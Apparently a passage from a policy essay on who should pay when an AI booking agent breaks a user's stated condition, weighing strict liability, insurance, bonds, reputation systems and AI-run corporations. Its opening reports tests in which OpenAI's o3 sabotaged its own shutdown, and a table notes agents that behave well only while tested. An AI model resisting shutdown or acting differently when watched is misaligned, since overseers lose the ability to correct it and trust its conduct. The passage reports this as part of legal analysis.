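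Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, reply that agents already adapt to costs and obstacles. For example, an agent may move its work to another computer if the one it is using is slow. They expect agents to adapt to legal penalties in the same way, whether or not software can feel anything. They also cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs, and did so less often after researchers reworded the instructions. Those tests show that an agent's behaviour depends on what it reads, but not that a court could steer it reliably.

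Both sides could be right, because an agent might avoid a penalty described in its current instructions and still learn nothing from one it received last week. In the Lisbon case, threatening a penalty would be roundabout anyway, because a provider that can tell its agent "a broken condition will cost you $380" can also tell it to check the cancellation terms.

Arbel and colleagues still think it is a mistake to punish only people and companies. They compare this to a legal system that could punish Walmart for an employee's murders but not the employee. People who use agents can't foresee or watch everything the agents do, just as employers can't with their staff. Hu and colleagues accept that holding the operator accountable works today, while operators can be identified. They expect it to work less well as agents delegate to other agents, and to fail once some agents run with no human in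 charge. The Lisbon booking is an easy case because a known company ran the agent and could have prevented the error.

Restricting an agent can be useful even if the agent learns nothing from it. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, sets out penalties that escalate from warnings to slower access, lost privileges and finally a ban. For agents without memory, these penalties contain the damage and alert the operator. If a provider stopped its agent from booking hotels until it had fixed the check on cancellation terms, this would help later users but would not return the Lisbon user's $380.

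### Finding someone who can pay

An error can have financial consequences for a person or company only if it can be traced to them. Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that this requires shared systems outside the agents, much as the web needs HTTPS. They want these systems to attribute actions to agents, users or other parties, shape how agents deal with others, and detect and remedy harm. For the Lisbon booking, the systems would have to link the order to the provider, require the cancellation terms to be stated before payment, and offer a route to a refund. Existing identity protocols handle part of the attribution, but a hotel that knows which agent placed an order still can't make anyone repay the guest.

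In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) treat identity as a foundation for systems shared by several organisations' agents. They say each agent must be linked to a responsible party whose identity anyone dealing with the agent can verify. Someone with a claim then still has a party to pursue if the operator replaces the agent. They also want each organisation to sign the log of its own agents' actions, though they note that a signature commits the organisation to its account without proving that the account is true.

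An investigator could still trace an agent that carries no identification to its owner. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes placing distinctive text, called a canary, where a harmful agent will read it, so that the agent's vendor can search for the text and find the owner. Simple canaries worked almost perfectly in tests where nobody tried to hide. This method would be more useful to a hotel that received 40 fake bookings from an unknown agent than to the Lisbon user, who already knows which company's agent they used.

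### Strict liability for providers

Under strict liability, the provider pays for a defined kind of failure even if it took reasonable care. The Lisbon user would have to show the instruction, the room's terms and the loss, but would not need an expert to assess how well the provider had tested its agent. The law would still have to define failure, and a workable definition is that the agent broke a condition the user had stated. If being unhappy with the room were enough, the provider would have to compensate users even when its agent had followed their instructions.

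An invented example shows how this could change a provider's decisions. Suppose a provider's agent makes a million hotel bookings a year at $380 each and breaks a stated condition in 3% of them. One in ten affected users has to cancel and loses the full price. An automatic check of the terms costs five cents per booking and catches 90% of errors.

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
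| Bookings that break a condition | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| Users who lose $380 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Users' total losses | $1,140,000 | $114,000 |
| Cost of the check | $0 | $50,000 |
| Losses plus check | $1,140,000 | $164,000 |

If users bear the losses, the check costs the provider $50,000 and saves it nothing directly, but if the provider bears them, the check saves it $976,000 a year. Even without the check, full compensation would cost $1.14 per booking, which the provider could add to its price.

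The calculation depends on how many users make claims. If only one in 50 of the users who lost money asked for it back, the provider would pay $22,800 a year without the check and $52,280 with it, so leaving the error alone would be cheaper. The check saves the provider money only if at least about 5% of those users claim. A refund button in the app could therefore matter as much as the liability rule.

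Arbel and colleagues object to making people pay for harm they could not practicably have prevented, because this deters nothing and may be unfair. The objection doesn't apply to the Lisbon error, which a simple check would have caught. Even when no check could catch an error, a provider that had to pay for it might not offer the riskiest services, or might ask the user first. The better argument against strict liability is that it invites users to claim falsely that they gave the agent a condition, and the cost of fighting these claims might drive small providers out of the market.

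No general rule of this kind protected the Lisbon user in late 2026. The EU's new no-fault rules for defective products don't cover purely financial losses, so lawmakers would have to write a new rule or extend an existing one.

### Insurance

Liability is useful only if the provider can pay. A start-up that goes bankrupt after a bad software update can't compensate its users, even if it is legally liable. Lawmakers could require providers to carry insurance, as many countries do for drivers, or leave the choice to the companies.

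An insurer that expected to pay $1,140,000 in claims and added 30% for its costs and profit would charge the provider in the example $1,482,000. If the provider added the check, the same formula would reduce the premium to $148,200. The provider would then have a financial reason to add the check, but only if the insurer measures the error rate and adjusts the price. If the insurer charged everyone $1,482,000, adding the check would leave the provider $50,000 worse off.

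Hu and colleagues write that the actuarial methods needed to insure agents do not yet exist. Insurers normally rely on years of claims data, but a provider can replace its model overnight and make that data obsolete. Many errors can also occur at once, which is harder for an insurer to handle than the same number of unrelated errors. Hu and colleagues cite an index of AI agents in which most products used one of three model families, so a fault in one model could lead to claims against many providers in the same week.

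Some insurers have tried to keep out of this market. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. Even without the exclusions, those policies probably wouldn't have paid the Lisbon user's $380, because they mainly cover injury and property damage. A provider would need cover for professional errors. By contrast, the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for companies whose AI tools perform worse than expected. Such a policy might not pay for errors made by an agent with a steady error rate of 3%, because that rate would be expected.

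Users can also have their own insurance, such as American Express's cover for incorrect purchases by AI. It can repay the user quickly without settling who was at fault. But unless the card company recovers the money from the agent's provider, the provider has no more reason than before to add checks against such mistakes.

### A deposit that pays when the agent fails

A bond is money the provider deposits with an independent party before taking orders. If the agent breaks a condition, that party pays the user from the deposit. The Lisbon user would send it the instruction and the hotel's terms, and receive $380 even if the provider refused to cooperate or had closed down.

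A bond of $100,000 would cover 263 claims of $380. The provider in the example would use it up in just over a month without the check, and in 10 to 11 months with it. The party holding the bond would therefore need the power to stop the agent's bookings until the provider topped up the bond. A deposit equal to the full price of every open booking would be safer for users, but if each booking stayed open for a month, the provider would have to set aside about $32 million. Insurance requires setting aside far less money because it relies on most bookings going well.

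Someone also has to decide whether the agent broke a condition. Software could do this when a signed record required free cancellation and the hotel's signed terms didn't allow it, but it couldn't easily decide whether an hour was long enough to change planes. If the provider chose and paid the judge of such disputes, users would have good reason to distrust the outcome.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents without assets pledge their reputation as collateral, as a cheaper form of security. An agent's reputation score would fall if it defaulted. This might discourage the agent's operator from cheating, but it wouldn't refund a user who had lost money on a hotel booking.

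Reid and colleagues suggest delaying the transaction instead, with a clearance period in which the people responsible for an agent could intervene before a deal became final. In their example, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only once, before the change, so it closes the deal above the new limit. A clearance period would help the Lisbon user only if the message sent during it mentioned that the room was non-refundable, and hotels might refuse to hold rooms for guests who hadn't yet committed.

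### Why reputation works badly for agents

Reputation is a way to punish bad conduct without a court. Buyers record what happened, others read the record, and a seller with a poor record loses business. Hu and colleagues argue that this works only under eight conditions, which agents built on language models don't meet. The table sets out their argument and shows how the Lisbon provider compares.

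| What reputation needs | The problem with agents, according to Hu and colleagues | The company that provides the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting identity | The name can stay the same while the model, instructions and tools change | Usually lasts for years |
| Consistent behaviour | An update or a new prompt can change it | Changes too, but the company decides when |
| Repeated dealings | A different system may turn up next time | Wants customers to return |
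| Memory | Operators can erase or edit what the agent remembers | Can keep complaints and logs |
| Visible conduct | An agent may behave well only while someone is testing it | Users often can't see errors either |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | The agent feels no loss | Loses subscribers and income |
| A costly new identity | A fresh copy costs almost nothing | Expensive for Meta, cheap for a tiny start-up |
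| Learning from others' punishment | Agents don't watch each other suffer consequences | Rivals can read about a scandal |

The title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states. Courts have long disagreed about how to judge such a person, and Hu and colleagues think agents are even harder to judge because an agent doesn't have a single body. Their distinction between an agent's "container", such as its name or web address, and its "configuration", the parts that determine how it behaves, is more useful than the comparison. Ratings are attached to the container, so they may not predict how an agent will handle future bookings if its configuration has changed.

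Operators can exploit this in several ways. They can build up good ratings with a capable model and then switch to a cheaper one under the same name. They can drop an agent with bad ratings and start another. They can also have an agent complete hundreds of small orders in a few hours, then use that record to win one large order and cheat on it.

*Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses the choice between keeping a good reputation and abandoning it. An agent or operator that cheats gains some of the money entrusted to it, but loses its reputation and has to pay for a new identity. Suppose a reputation is worth $2,000 in future profit and a new identity costs $10. Cheating on a $380 booking would lose money, but cheating on a $5,000 one would net $2,990. Raising the cost of a new identity to $4,000 would make cheating on the larger booking unprofitable too.

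*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied ERC-8004, the draft standard for registering agents on Ethereum, and found that most registered identities were placeholders with no working agent behind them. Reputation scores on all three blockchains it covered showed widespread signs of manipulation through fake identities (Sybil attacks). The study recommends accepting feedback only from verifiable transactions and making scores more expensive to influence when more money is at stake. Reid and colleagues warn of similar attacks on shared reputation systems, where agents' reports about each other can distort the scores.

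Even honest ratings can miss mistakes. In the Lisbon case, the user would probably have given the agent five stars that day because it reported a room under budget. Nine in ten users in the invented example never need to cancel, so they may never notice the mistake. A useful record would compare bookings with users' instructions instead of relying on ratings.

Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation is structurally inapplicable to agents and that people should restrict and monitor them instead. One of their proposals is to tie an agent's identity to its exact configuration, so that any change would trigger a new evaluation and reset its reputation. But products that change every week would never build up a record, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled how large a change must be to count.

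Their paper is a conceptual argument, and its conclusion is too broad for consumer products. They accept that corporate reputation works because shareholders, managers and staff suffer when a company fails. That is also true of Meta or OpenAI, so a published error rate for each provider could influence users even if a score for each agent meant little. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses a similar remedy for agents that return under new names: new agents inherit their creators' collective reputation. It also considers a harsher system in which other agents must refuse to deal with a sanctioned agent or face sanctions themselves. That might stop a fraudster, but after an ordinary booking error it could leave an innocent user with an agent that every hotel refuses to deal with.

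### An agent with its own money

Arbel and colleagues propose to give AI systems something to lose. Their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would be a legal person that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and the state would keep a public record of its owners.

The AI system in charge of the A-corp would control it through a digital key, which it could use to sign contracts and give other systems limited permissions, such as making purchases of up to $100. The law would treat every properly signed action as the A-corp's own, so the A-corp couldn't escape a contract by blaming a subordinate agent. If it caused harm, a court could take its money, including the money it needed for computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect the AI systems in charge to protect those funds by giving wide permissions only to systems that share their goals.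 A-corps that chose these systems badly would run out of money and disappear.

The effect on the Lisbon booking would depend on who owned the A-corp. Suppose the user owned it and put in $400. The A-corp would be the hotel's customer, the hotel would keep $380, and the user would have lost the money through their own company. This would protect the user's other savings if the agent booked 40 rooms by mistake, but nobody would repay the $380. If the provider owned the A-corp, the user could sue the A-corp for the $380 but could recover only what it had.

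The main objection to legal personhood for agents is that it would let providers shift liability onto companies with few assets. A provider could create a separate A-corp for every thousand users and put $500 in each. Three successful claims of $380 against one A-corp would come to $1,140, but the users would have only $500 to share, while the parent company kept its profits.

Arbel and colleagues reply that owners with limited liability can still lose what they have invested. Courts can also hold owners personally liable ("pierce the corporate veil") if they gave the company too little money, mixed its funds with their own or used it for fraud. A person who negligently built a harmful system would remain liable for that negligence. Arbel and colleagues want courts to be quick to act against shell companies, and would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was necessary.

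This reply is sound in principle but weak for small claims. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case that they cite, a taxi injured a pedestrian. Its owner ran his fleet through ten companies, each with two cabs and only the minimum insurance the law required. The state's highest court held that this was not enough to make him personally liable. Few people would pay for such a lawsuit to recover $380. A legal minimum for each A-corp's capital or insurance would protect users better, though the protection would then come mostly from the bond or policy, and legal personhood would add little.

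Law professor Lynn LoPucki would ban businesses run by algorithms. He thinks they would be useful mainly for crime and could move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues answer that governments could refuse unregistered A-corps access to markets and computing power. Their proposal makes more sense for future agents that run businesses for months with little supervision than for an assistant that books a room on one person's instructions.

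### Who can prevent the error most cheaply

If the loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, the Lisbon provider is the obvious candidate. Only it had both the instruction and the room's terms, and in the invented example it could have compared them for five cents. The model's developer could make such mistakes less common, but it doesn't see each hotel's terms before payment. The booking site could add a cancellation filter to its search, which would help every agent that used it.

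| Proposal | Who pays first? | Would the user get $380? | Does the provider gain by adding the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Provider | Yes, if it is solvent | Yes, if enough users claim |
| Provider's insurance | Insurer | Yes, if the policy covers financial loss | Only if the premium follows the error rate |
| Bond | Holder of the provider's deposit | Yes, until the deposit runs out | Yes, if the provider must top it up |
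| Reputation | Nobody | No | Only if users hear about errors |
| A-corp owned by the user | User, through the A-corp | No | Hardly |
| A-corp owned by the provider | A-corp | Yes, if it has enough money | Yes, if the provider must keep it funded |

Strict liability for breaches of stated conditions makes the provider bear the loss, because it can easily check whether those conditions are met. Compulsory insurance or a bond would ensure that small providers could pay. A provider that has paid can still pursue the model's developer under their contract.

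The same reasoning sometimes makes the user responsible. A traveller who needs two hours between flights can say so in a few seconds, while a provider would have to guess each customer's tolerance for risk. Holding providers strictly liable for every unstated preference would be expensive and would probably make agents ask too many questions.

Compensation also does little to stop a provider from steering users towards rooms that earn it a $38 commission. The provider could repay every user who had to cancel and still profit from the other bookings. To make steering unprofitable, a regulator or court would have to take away the commissions on all affected bookings, including those of guests who enjoyed their stay.
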